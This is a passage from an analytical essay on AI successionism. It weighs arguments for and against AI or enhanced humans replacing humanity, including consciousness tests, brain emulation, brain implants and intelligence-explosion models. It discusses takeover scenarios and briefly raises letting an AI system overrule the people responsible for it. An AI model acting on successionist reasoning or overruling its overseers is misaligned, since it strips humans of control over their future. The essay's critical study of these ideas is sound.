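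Even so, people are entitled to care specially about their own. A mother who admits that the child next door is kinder and cleverer than hers has no duty to exchange them. *Alignment and succession* defends a similar loyalty towards humanity, which it calls "territoriality". On this view, people may protect themselves and their descendants, and keep power over their own lives, even if someone has proved that another arrangement would be better. Samuel makes a related argument in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans.

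Some readers of the essay argued the successionists' side. One asked why AI developers, or the AIs themselves, should not be territorial too, in which case the strongest party would win. Another felt no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to an AI civilisation of that time, because he expected neither to share his values. Samuel herself concedes that "human" has never been a fixed category, because humans have always changed themselves, for example by farming food that reshaped their jaws.

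The objection about territorial AIs has less force while no such AIs exist. Nobody loses anything if people decline to create successors, but living people lose their place in the world if they create successors who displace them. Once AIs with interests of their own existed, they would also have claims, and loyalty to humanity would not justify ignoring them. Committed successionists will deny that this difference in who loses matters, because they think a universe without the better lives is worse even if nobody misses those lives. Much of the disagreement depends on whether it can be wrong not to create someone.

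### Whether anyone would benefit

Successors can have better lives only if they are conscious. The physicist Max Tegmark, in his book *Life 3.0*, classifies life by how much of itself it can change. Insects are mostly limited to what evolution gave them, humans can also learn, and machines might redesign their hardware as well as their software. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) says he used to believe in replacement and still finds Tegmark's picture compelling, since no scientific law makes humans superior to machines. But this picture only describes abilities, and a system might outperform people at every task without being conscious.

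In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the danger of a civilisation with immense wealth and advanced technology but no conscious beings to benefit from it, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. He also explained how it could arise without anyone choosing it. In a competitive economy of digital minds, a business might find it cheaper to split work among specialised programs than to employ whole minds that play, love and feel. If conscious experience added nothing to output, competition would gradually remove it. Such a civilisation would be a self-emergent successor in the full sense, but worthless by the successionists' own standard.

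There is no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) describes one that the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed in 1960, in which the tester teaches a robot English, teaches it not to lie, and asks whether it is a person. The first robot to answer "yes" would qualify as one. This test would not work on today's language models because they learn from the writing of people who have feelings, so they could say "yes" convincingly whether or not they felt anything. Training them to be honest would not give them knowledge of their own inner workings.

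Faggella can reply that an unconscious machine would not be a worthy successor, since consciousness is what he wants to preserve. That reply is consistent, but it implies that nobody should hand over the world before there is a test for consciousness. Suppose that a human future is worth 1, a future of conscious successors is worth 10, a future of unconscious ones is worth nothing, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the successors would be conscious. Replacing humanity at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, compared with 1 for never doing it. Waiting for a test, and then replacing humanity only if the successors are conscious, has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. Whatever the numbers, waiting adds the value of the human future in the cases where the successors are unconscious.

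This calculation leaves out the drawbacks of delay, and waiting helps only if people can discover the answer to the question and stay in control long enough to act on it. But someone can accept everything successionists say about value and still oppose handing over the world now. The successors might also be conscious and miserable, which would be worse than if they were not conscious at all.

### What "more value" means

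Successionists need some idea of what successors would have more of. *Alignment and succession* objects that the usual candidates lead to absurd results when taken to the limit. For example, complexity is greatest in random noise, on one standard mathematical measure, and entropy is greatest in a thin cloud of gas. Faggella uses his own term, "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life, but the essay argues that a new word does not solve the problem. It gives the example of a walker in a forest who is offered plastic plants and drones in place of the trees, with more of every property the walker likes. The walker cannot list everything that makes the forest good, so no list of improved properties would guarantee that nothing had been lost.

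One reader thought the story was rigged. He described a better forest, with fireflies, fruit trees, redwoods with natural handholds, more kinds of animals and no ticks, and said he would gladly see it replace many ordinary forests. He also imagined a person fifty years from now who knows an AI so well, and finds it so compassionate and intelligent, that he would rather have it succeed him than have children. This preference would rest on ordinary affection, not on a formula that could go wrong. It is the most attractive version of successionism, but it is also very modest, because it concerns one man's choice about his own descendants after decades of acquaintance.

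The argument does not show that actual successors would be like that. Patel raised this difficulty with Sutton by pointing out that the Nazis were human, yet anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would be alarmed at handing power to them. Sutton answered that how people feel about change depends on how good they think things are now, and that he thinks they are "pretty bad". Patel replied that a Russian with good reason to want the tsar gone would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was being proposed.

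### Consent and inevitability

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, and called this a very important point. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession is inevitable, which starts from the fact that humanity has no common view and nobody to speak for it. If so, humanity cannot consent to a successor either, and people who object will have one imposed on them. *Can Humanity Survive AI* reports that Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, put this complaint bluntly in response to Sutton and Page, saying that what they want amounts to playing dice with humanity.

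A successionist might answer that consent could come one person at a time. Some people would merge with machines, others would choose AI companions over children, and the human population would shrink without anyone using force. The successionist might add that no generation consents to its replacement by the next, and that the young have always had values their grandparents found strange. But children grow up among older people who teach them and share power with them for decades, and they depend on institutions their parents built. Individual consent makes succession less like conquest, but people who never chose to merge could still lose their say because of others' free choices, as the untreated would in Bernal's scheme.

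Sutton also replies that most people already have no say in who controls nuclear weapons or what their governments do. He thinks they would do better to attend to their families and local goals than to insist that the whole future go their way. This is sensible advice about humility, but local goals depend on the wider world. A family cannot plan its life if an economy of machines has priced it out of housing, so even people who care only about family and local matters have a stake in who controls the wider world.

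Successionists could avoid the question of consent if succession were inevitable, but Sutton's case is too weak to establish that. Countries with deep disagreements have sometimes agreed to restrict a technology, as they did with chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so a common policy is possible without a world government. In some earlier slides, Sutton put the chance that nobody will ever create human-level AI at 10 per cent. On that estimate alone, succession to AI would be likely at most, although augmented humans might provide another route.

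Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, it would not follow that succession is good, or that people should stop resisting it, since they can often delay or soften what they cannot prevent. Sutton himself says that some forms of succession could be better than others. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who could see no future except the permanent rule of a superintelligence, which he hoped would be benevolent. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her. He agrees with Sutton about what will happen but not that it is desirable. Announcing that something is inevitable is also risky, because people who believe it may give up efforts that would have worked.

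### Whether successors could be humanity

Some of the argument would disappear if successors were the next generation of humans. Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or as something alien. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli starts from the more basic question of what kind of thing a human person is.

Animalism is the philosophical view that each of us is a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. If it is right, a digital machine could never be one of us, however much it knew or cared about others. Rival theories hold that we are minds or selves, which last as long as our memory, consciousness, character and plans remain continuous enough. Their supporters point to an imaginary operation in which surgeons move a person's working brain into another body. Many people think the person would go with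 the brain. If we are minds, and the right software could have the same kind of mental states, some superintelligent AIs might count among us.

Both views raise problems for people who worry about human extinction. If our descendants slowly evolved into a new species that spoke some of our languages, appreciated our art and improved on our technology, few would call this extinction. Sauchelli therefore considers expanding "us" to include any biological species suitably related to ours. But transhumanists who expect to survive as uploads cannot accept a definition that requires biology. Without that requirement, a future in which only AIs remain might no longer count as the end of humanity. Sauchelli doesn't choose between the theories, but he doubts that present AI systems could be some of us, because he is not convinced that digital machines can have the relevant kind of consciousness.

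Even if he is wrong about that, belonging to the same kind is different from surviving. I will not live on through my neighbour, though he is one of us. An AI that learned from a billion people's writing would not have any of their memories or intentions in the way an upload is supposed to. The researcher at Faggella's symposium was relying on something closer to the preservation a library provides, which does not keep a people from dying out.

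Calling successors human would not settle who controls the future, because humanity would then be in control by definition, even if no one now alive had any influence. Humanity would be in control in the same sense under a human dictator served by obedient AI.

### How much the ideas matter

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres argued in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that ideas like these drive the attempt to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task. TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements that they say share members, wealthy funders and a hope of utopia through technology. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics, with Huxley as one link. They argue that it leads companies to pursue a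 system nobody can properly test, because engineers cannot specify what a general-purpose system is supposed to do. They also argue that the promise of utopia, or the threat of extinction, draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as badly paid data workers and the targets of biased software. They recommend building systems with a defined purpose that engineers can test.

Gebru and Torres's critique is part of a long-running quarrel between people working on AI's present harms and people worried about catastrophe. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's discovery that the two groups "despise each other". One reply to the critique is that an idea's origins do not make it false. Transhumanists add that eugenic governments sterilised people by force, whereas the *Transhumanist Declaration*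 defends individual choice. That difference is real, but free choices can still rest on a ranking of people by intelligence, which is part of what the critics object to.

The bundle also groups people with opposing aims. Many effective altruists and longtermists regard superintelligence as a leading threat to humanity, and some of them campaign to stop it. Torres's 2026 article lists Eliezer Yudkowsky among those who think posthumans should replace biological people, yet he is best known for demanding a halt to the development of superintelligence. The article itself describes a serious dispute between those who want to become posthuman and those who would let machines displace everyone. *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026), a review of two books on these movements, objects to what it calls a "false symmetry" between transhumanism and antihumanism. A shared label can help trace where ideas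 came from and who funded their spread, but it doesn't reliably show what a particular person wants.

There is reason to think transhumanist ideas affected what AI companies built at the start. When DeepMind's founders set out to build general AI in 2010, few investors saw a business in it, and some of their early money came from people who already took the singularity seriously. Personal belief could still matter a lot. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, summarises Sun's view that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their private convictions may shape decisions for a whole civilisation.

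Money and rivalry are now enough to explain most of the effort to build AI. Microsoft and Amazon sell AI for the same reasons they sell other software, and governments want it for their armies and economies. These incentives would remain even if every successionist changed their mind. Vinge based his argument against a ban on the same pressures.

People may also come to favor AI successors because they already work on AI. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, suggests that people who see the risks of AI find them painful to think about, which makes them receptive to any view that presents the replacement of humanity as good news. Kulveit lists other, more popular ways of relieving the same discomfort, such as believing that it is better for "the good guys" to build the technology. That discomfort would explain why successionism appears among people whose jobs and status already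 depend on AI. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, and it could be used to discredit almost any comforting belief, including the belief that the risks are small.

Ideology is therefore most likely to matter where commercial and national pressures leave leaders some choice, such as whether to let an AI system overrule the people responsible for it. A chief executive who sees AI as humanity's rightful heir has less reason to refuse to allow this than one who sees it as a tool, even if both face the same competitors.

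## Enhanced humans and uploaded minds as successors

Someone who fears an alien machine might prefer enhanced humans or uploaded minds as successors, because they would start with human motives. How reassuring that is depends on how far enhancement could raise ability and who would get it first.

### Choosing and editing genes

Differences in intelligence between people depend partly on thousands of genetic variants, nearly all with tiny effects. Geneticists can add up the estimated effects of the variants a person carries to get a score, which predicts test results weakly. A clinic can calculate this score for each embryo that a couple produces through in vitro fertilisation, and the couple can choose the embryo with the highest one. The average gain in IQ points is roughly:

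gain = 15 × √(r² / 2) × m

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely scores vary. The term r² is the share of the differences in IQ between people that the genetic score predicts, and it is halved because siblings are more alike than strangers. The last term, m, is the number of standard deviations between the best embryo and the average one, about 1.5 for ten embryos and 2.5 for a hundred. If the score predicted a tenth of the differences, choosing among ten embryos would add about 5 points, and among a hundred about 8. Real gains would probably be smaller, because the scores work less well for comparing siblings.

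Some American companies already offer parents such predictions. Editing an embryo's genes could in principle achieve more than choosing among embryos, but it would take hundreds of accurate changes, and geneticists often cannot tell which variants cause a difference and which are only correlated with it. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first children born from edited embryos, which he had edited to try to make the children resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

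*The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (Thomas, 2024) notes that transhumanists who do not expect an imminent explosion in AI tend to see genetic engineering and drugs as more realistic ways to boost human intelligence. Embryo selection is the closest to ordinary medicine, but a child takes about twenty years to grow up, and one round of selection produces someone somewhat cleverer but not superhuman. An enhanced caste might emerge after several generations of selection, so everyone else would have a long time to notice.

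### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and translates it into commands for a machine. Some interfaces read signals through the scalp, while others use electrodes implanted in the brain, which give a sharper signal but carry risks such as bleeding and infection. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) distinguishes enhancements, which change how a person's body or mind works, from tools such as a calculator, which does a sum without improving the user's arithmetic. Most present interfaces are closer to tools. Versions that also stimulate the brain, and so might alter thinking directly, are still in development.

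In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a disc of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into the area of his brain that controls movement. Arbaugh moves a cursor by intending to move it. Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September, according to a Reuters report quoted by Human Progress. No regulator has approved the device for general use.

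Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an enthusiast site's digest of the company's announcements, reports that several participants reached 8 to 10 bits per second, about what an able-bodied person achieves with a mouse. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) Some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that a paralysed participant using another system typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6 per cent of them wrong. Paradromics, a rival company, claims over 200 bits per second in *Think Fast*, but on a benchmark it introduced itself.

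These implants can transform a paralysed person's life, but none has made anyone better at planning or science. Judging by the published speeds, they mostly restore users to what other people can do with their hands. To produce a successor, an implant would have to improve thinking itself, and nobody has shown how to do that.

### Copying a brain into software

Whole brain emulation could raise ability much further than either of these. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes it from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if a friend asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would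 probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or know that it didn't.

Brain emulation has three stages. In scanning, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each one in enough detail to show the connections between neurons, called synapses. Most participants at Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop thought this would take a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. In translation, software aligns the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses and estimates how strongly each one acts. The result is a database of parts and connections. In simulation, a computer starts from the database and repeatedly applies rules for how each neuron and synapse changes from one instant to the next. The emulated brain also needs a simulated body and surroundings, or a robot, so that it can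 sense and act.

Brain emulation requires understanding how the brain's parts behave, but not how they produce intelligence. It also relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that events below some level of detail make no difference to larger ones. For example, engineers can emulate an old computer from its bits without tracking the electrons in its circuits. If the brain has no such level, and the movements of single molecules matter everywhere, emulation is infeasible. Most of the workshop's participants expected the right level to lie between the firing of individual neurons and the chemistry inside them.

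Scientists have fully mapped only very small brains. The table uses figures from Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* and from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring maps |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | complete for ten animals |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for two animals |
| Mouse | about 70 million | small regions only |
| Human | about 86 billion | no complete map |

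The cost of mapping neurons has fallen from about $16,500 each for the first worm to about $100 each for recent small animals. Schons calculates that mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require a cost of one cent per neuron. Correcting tracing errors was until recently the most laborious part of the work, but software for doing it is improving quickly. Recording live activity is harder. The best recordings cover about half the neurons of an immobilised worm for a few minutes, and without activity data modellers cannot properly set the strengths and timings in their equations.

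Size is a poor guide to progress in simulation. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run AI), at 1/120 of natural speed. But the simulation was not a copy of a human brain, because the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells and gave each neuron a fraction of its real number of synapses.

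Claims about small brains need the same care. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced that his company, Eon Systems, had used the fly's wiring map to control a virtual body with "91% behavior accuracy". Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington posted what they called a digital sphinx, a virtual fly body that walks under the control of a network based on a worm's brain. The team had used an automatic training procedure to connect the network to the body. As The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains, a virtual fly's ability to walk is therefore weak evidence that a fly's brain is controlling it. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report on the field, conceded that the company's model was not a full copy.

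Schons guesses that a convincing emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive within three to eight years, and a human one by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He says the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would be a generic human mind rather than a particular person's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. These are informed guesses, and fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

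Brain emulation, even as a distant prospect, supports premise 1, that successors far more able than humans can arise. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would act as intelligently as the original. Searle's doubts about machine understanding do not affect this argument, because Chalmers measures intelligence here by behaviour alone. However, the argument supports only human-level intelligence, and whether emulations could exceed that level depends on what people could do with a mind once it was software.

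### A thousand copies at a hundred times the speed

The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) explores a future economy of "ems", or emulated people. A firm that trains one excellent em can make as many copies, with the same skills, as its computers can run. In Hanson's scenario, nearly all ems descend from a few hundred unusually productive people. Competition between copies drives wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware. Biological humans cannot live on so little, so they lose their jobs, though those who own investments can live on them. The economy doubles every few weeks or months, and ems make most of the decisions because they do most of the work.

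Ems could come to run firms and ministries even if they were decent, hard-working and fond of their biological relatives. Ambitious ems would want power for ordinary human reasons, and they would have advantages no politician has had. They could keep backups of themselves, put a copy in every department, and do a week's thinking while an opponent slept overnight.

Suppose that one engineer becomes 1,000 copies that run at 100 times human speed. In a calendar year they live through

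1,000 × 100 × 1 = 100,000 subjective person-years,

as much time as 2,500 people spend in forty-year careers. Chalmers keeps speed separate from intelligence, and by that standard the copies would be no cleverer than the engineer. They might still outdo any human organisation at work that yields to patience.

Hardware would severely limit uploaded minds at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online essay, estimates that running one emulation would take about 20,000 high-end GPUs and cost $40,000 an hour. The essay's author made these rough estimates with an AI model's help. A thousand emulations would need 20 million GPUs, half the world's stock at the end of 2026 under the forecast the essay uses, and would cost about $350 billion a year.

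Spending more would not raise the speed to 100 times human speed. The program has to update every neuron about 10,000 times per simulated second, and all the processors must exchange results before the next update. At that speed, each update would have to finish in a millionth of a second, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return. The essay puts the practical limit near five times human speed. The thousand copies would then do 5,000 person-years of work a year instead of 100,000. These figures are for current chips and a detailed model of each neuron. Better chips or a simpler model could change them greatly, and Hanson assumes that they do in the world he describes.

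The need to coordinate would also reduce the gain, as would work that can't be divided. If 5 per cent of a project must be done in sequence, a thousand copies finish only 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/1,000) ≈ 20 times faster than one copy, however well they cooperate. Running the copies faster would speed up their thinking but not physical processes. A chemical test that takes a day would last 100 subjective days for someone running at 100 times human speed. The copies would also share the engineer's blind spots at first, and as their experiences diverged they might start to disagree about who was in charge.

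Uploaded minds would depend on the owners of their hardware, so they might have no power even if they were the most capable workers on Earth, while the owners might have a great deal. Uploaded minds would gain control only if the owners could no longer manage without them, or if the law let them own property and vote. If every copy could vote, anyone with enough computers could win an election by running more copies.

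### Merging with AI as a defence

Some people want to use enhancement to keep up with machines. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that a machine takeover was almost inevitable, because firms profit from automation and armies compete to make weapons more autonomous. He proposed that humans become part machine in response. In 2002 surgeons connected electrodes to a nerve in his own arm, and he used its signals to move a robotic hand across the Atlantic. Kurzweil also expects people to merge with their machines. Musk argues that people must merge with AI or become obsolete, though Erler and Müller observe that it is much less clear how this would happen.

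A human partner might slow the machine down. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, whose work Paradromics summarises, estimate that all human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second, although billions of neurons produce it. Musk has predicted that implants will exceed today's rates by orders of magnitude, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. But if the limit is how fast a person can decide, a faster connection will not remove it.

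A defender of merging could answer that people need only make the important choices. Ten bits are enough to pick one plan out of 1,024, so a person could steer a very fast system at one decision per second. But choosing well requires understanding the plans, and reading a thousand of them takes far longer than a second. A person could also make the choice with a keyboard, so this answer gives no reason to have surgery. Kurzweil proposes letting the artificial part do more and more of the thinking. That removes the bottleneck by making the biological part unimportant, and whether the person is still in charge then depends on the artificial part's goals. An implant that can stimulate the brain might make matters worse, since Erler and Müller warn that outsiders could hijack such devices, which would give a hostile AI a route into the minds that were supposed to resist it.

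Merging might also protect only those who could afford it. Thomas describes a split between libertarian transhumanists, who stress each person's right to upgrade, and "techno-progressives", who want the benefits to reach everyone. Thomas doubts that the techno-progressives' hope can survive under present-day capitalism. People with much greater ability could use their head start to write rules that keep others from catching up. Mobile phones, the usual counterexample, went from a luxury to a common possession in a few decades, but owning an early phone did not help anyone stop others from getting one. Public provision of enhancement would help if governments began it before the gap opened. It would not make enhancement voluntary, because soldiers have to follow orders and a worker whose colleagues all have implants may feel unable to refuse.

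Rule by enhanced people may be better than rule by machines with no human feelings, as advocates of merging can argue. But many human elites have been cruel, and an elite that no longer needed other people's labour would have less reason to compromise.

Timing may be the hardest problem, because a defence has to be ready before the attack. Selected embryos take two decades to become adults, implants do not yet improve thinking, and Schons puts human emulation in the late 2040s at the earliest. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects AI to match people across nearly all intellectual work within 20 years, and probably within 10. If that is right, machines will surpass unenhanced humans before enhanced humans or emulations do.

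AI might then speed up human enhancement. The same essay estimates that, even with superhuman AI, human emulation would take at least six months and probably more than a year, because technicians must grow cells, test the method on mice and process a whole brain. Meanwhile, people would be relying on the AI to behave well, which is the problem merging was meant to solve. An international halt to AI development could provide the time instead, but a world able to enforce one would have less need of the defence. Early results might also be unreliable, because small chemical changes alter personality, and the essay warns that a slightly inaccurate upload could be "effectively drunk or insane".

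Merging might therefore let people share in a future that is already safe, but it doesn't look like a way to make the future safe. Modest enhancement could still contribute to other safeguards, for instance if somewhat cleverer researchers found better ways to control AI.

### When an enhanced person becomes a successor

Chalmers considers a gradual form of uploading in which surgeons replace a man's brain one per cent at a time with artificial parts that work exactly the same way. After the first operation, his friends would find the same person with the same memories. It is hard to believe that any later operation would kill him, and if he survives each one, he survives the whole replacement. Yet if a scanner copied his brain without harming it, he would wake up beside his copy, and most people would say the copy was someone else. Chalmers takes both arguments seriously and regards gradual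 replacement as the safest way to upload.

Whether the man survives is a separate question from whether he has become a successor. With all his neurons replaced, he thinks no faster or better than before, so he is no more able to take over the world than other people are. A woman with an entirely biological brain could be a successor if drugs or genes had made her and people like her far more capable than everyone else. Succession depends on the gap in ability, and the material of the brain matters only because of what it allows. The man's artificial brain may allow a lot, because someone could now copy it or speed it up.

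Suppose that each operation also makes him 5 per cent faster. After a hundred operations he thinks about 131 times as fast as he did before (1.05^100). No single operation turned him into a different kind of being, and he might sincerely insist that he is the same man with the same values. If everyone had the same operations at the same pace, humanity would have changed itself and could still govern itself. But if only he and a few friends had them, the others would have successors among them once they could no longer follow, check or overrule the group's decisions. They might not notice when this happened, since the group's members would still have familiar names and faces.

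## AI systems that build better AI systems

New software can be ready to use in less than the twenty years a person takes to grow up. If AI could take over improving AI, machines might pass the human level and continue to improve. How far they would get depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next.

### From better designers to superintelligence

In a 1965 article, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

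Chalmers explains how each generation of machines could design a better one. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design a better machine than any that people could design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one better than itself. Its successor can do the same, for the same reason.

However, a series of machines in which each is better than the last may never improve much overall. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machines never get more than about 21 per cent above their starting point. If every generation adds 10 per cent, fifty generations multiply the starting level by more than 100. Chalmers therefore needs a further assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.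 A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker can then make one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. He thinks this assumption is if anything too cautious, because small differences in design ability seem to have large effects even among humans. For example, Turing helped to invent the computer, which an average person would not have done.

Chalmers's full argument has three premises. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The extension premise is that people or machines will soon extend this to AI more intelligent than any human. The amplification premise is that this AI will lead to superintelligence, which Chalmers places about as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The proportionality thesis supports the amplification premise.

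Chalmers's argument from brain emulation supports the equivalence premise. Penrose and others have argued that the brain does something no ordinary computer program can do, but Chalmers replies that engineers could use whatever physical process is responsible in an artificial system. His case for the extension premise assumes that people can improve the method that first produces human-level AI. Copying a brain might not meet this condition, because it produces a human mind without showing how to build a better one. Machine learning probably would, since developers routinely improve their training methods and run them on more data and faster chips.

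Chalmers allowed centuries for the equivalence premise and decades for each of the others. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. His argument assumes there are no "defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention. Someone can therefore accept his conclusion but still reject premise 4 and believe that constraint will work.

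For simplicity, he also assumed that a single measure of intelligence can rank any two systems. Real AI systems have very uneven abilities. One that writes excellent code might be poor at deciding which code is worth writing. Whether it could design its own successor would depend on which of these abilities was limiting progress.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is the most detailed critique of this argument. He holds that the claim of sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is extraordinary and needs strong evidence, but that its supporters have mostly offered short arguments about what a clever designer could do.

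One of his main objections is that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers usually solve the easy problems first, so each advance takes more work than the last. Computer chips are the standard example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for decades, but economists estimate that keeping up this pace takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If improving machine intelligence gets harder in the same way, a machine 10 per cent better at research might face a problem 20 per cent harder, and the gains would shrink.

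Bottlenecks are a separate problem, because improving one input to research helps less and less while the others stay the same. An AI system might quickly produce a thousand promising ideas, but someone still has to test them on real chips, and producing ideas faster doesn't make the tests faster. Thorstad adds that hardware faces physical limits, since transistors are approaching the size of a few atoms and every chip needs power and cooling.

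He also points out that large increases in computing power have often produced much smaller increases in performance. In chess, each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of rating points, so steady progress has required exponential growth in hardware. Chalmers's comparison with Turing is weak evidence because it relies on a single historical difference between people who also differed in education and opportunity. It gives no reason to expect the same ratio to hold through fifty generations of machines.

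Defenders of the argument can accept that ideas get harder to find. The transistor count kept doubling because the number of researchers grew fast enough to compensate. Human researchers are slow to train, but the number of copies of an AI researcher is limited only by the computers available to run them, and better software lets the same computers run more copies. So research effort in AI might grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, even though this is hard to achieve in other fields.

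Better software could partly ease bottlenecks by reducing the computing power that experiments need, and AI researchers could choose their experiments more carefully. This helps only up to a point, because some experiments need a full-sized model, and nobody knows in advance how many. The chess example is hard to interpret, because the same gain in rating points may be worth more at some levels than at others. Similarly, a company that sells research may get no value from a system until it can fully solve a problem.

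An intelligence explosion could also produce successors even if it ended early. Premise 1 requires minds far more able than humans, but not endless growth. Chalmers thinks the human brain is unlikely to be close to the best that physics allows. Thorstad's objections are strongest against the version of the argument in which human-level AI leads almost automatically to explosive growth. They do not settle how quickly effort grows relative to difficulty.

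### A race between effort and difficulty

Economists who study research have a simple model for comparing the two. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. If AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays the same, the rate at which A improves is

dA/dt = c · A^(λ + 1 − β)

Here c is a constant that sets the overall speed, and λ is the return to research effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of AI researchers would double the rate of progress, but λ is probably lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. The parameter β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Each time A doubles, the percentage improvement from a given amount of effort falls by a factor of 2^β.

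Better software lets the same computers do more research, so effort grows in proportion to A. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the percentage rate of progress by 2^λ through extra effort and divides it by 2^β through extra difficulty. If λ is greater than β, this rate rises. If β is greater, it falls, even though no human is holding progress back. If they are equal, A grows at a steady percentage rate.

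Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling of A takes 12 months. In this model, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ exceeds β by about 0.51, that factor is 0.7, so the doublings take 12 months, 8.4 months, 5.9 months and so on, and the total time converges to 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months. If β exceeds λ by about 0.26, the factor is 1.2 and the total time grows without limit.

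| Doublings of A | Each takes 0.7 times as long | Each takes the same time | Each takes 1.2 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 months | 60 months | 89 months |
| 10 | 39 months | 10 years | 26 years |
| 20 | just under 40 months | 20 years | 187 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. They take just over three years in one case and a generation in the other, although progress starts at the same speed in both.

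Taken literally, the 0.7 case means infinitely good software after 40 months, which is impossible. For the tenth doubling, software quality would have to double in about 15 days, and for the twentieth, in about 10 hours. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, and an experiment has to finish before anyone can learn from it. There must also be some best possible program for any given computer. The acceleration would therefore end at some point, but the model does not show whether that would be after two doublings or twelve, which matters a great deal for premise 1.

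Scarce computing power would weaken the loop before it reached any of these limits. Suppose research effort depends equally on researchers and on computers for experiments, so that doubling only the researchers multiplies effort by √2. Then λ/2 replaces λ in the model. With λ = 1 and β = 0.6, each doubling would take 0.76 times as long as the last if only researchers mattered, but 1.07 times as long if experiments mattered too, and the explosion would become a gradual slowdown. If researchers could not substitute for experiments at all, the available computers would limit progress however many researchers there were. Software that allowed experiments to use less computing power would counteract this constraint.

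Companies also keep buying chips, so in practice the loop would not be limited to a fixed stock of them. But factories and power stations take years to build, so an intelligence explosion that depended on new ones would leave people more time to respond.

The values of λ and β for AI research are uncertain. Researchers can estimate them from past progress in software, but they have only a few years of data from a period when staff, computing power and methods were all growing together. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a new economic model of this kind. They too leave open whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself.

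### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

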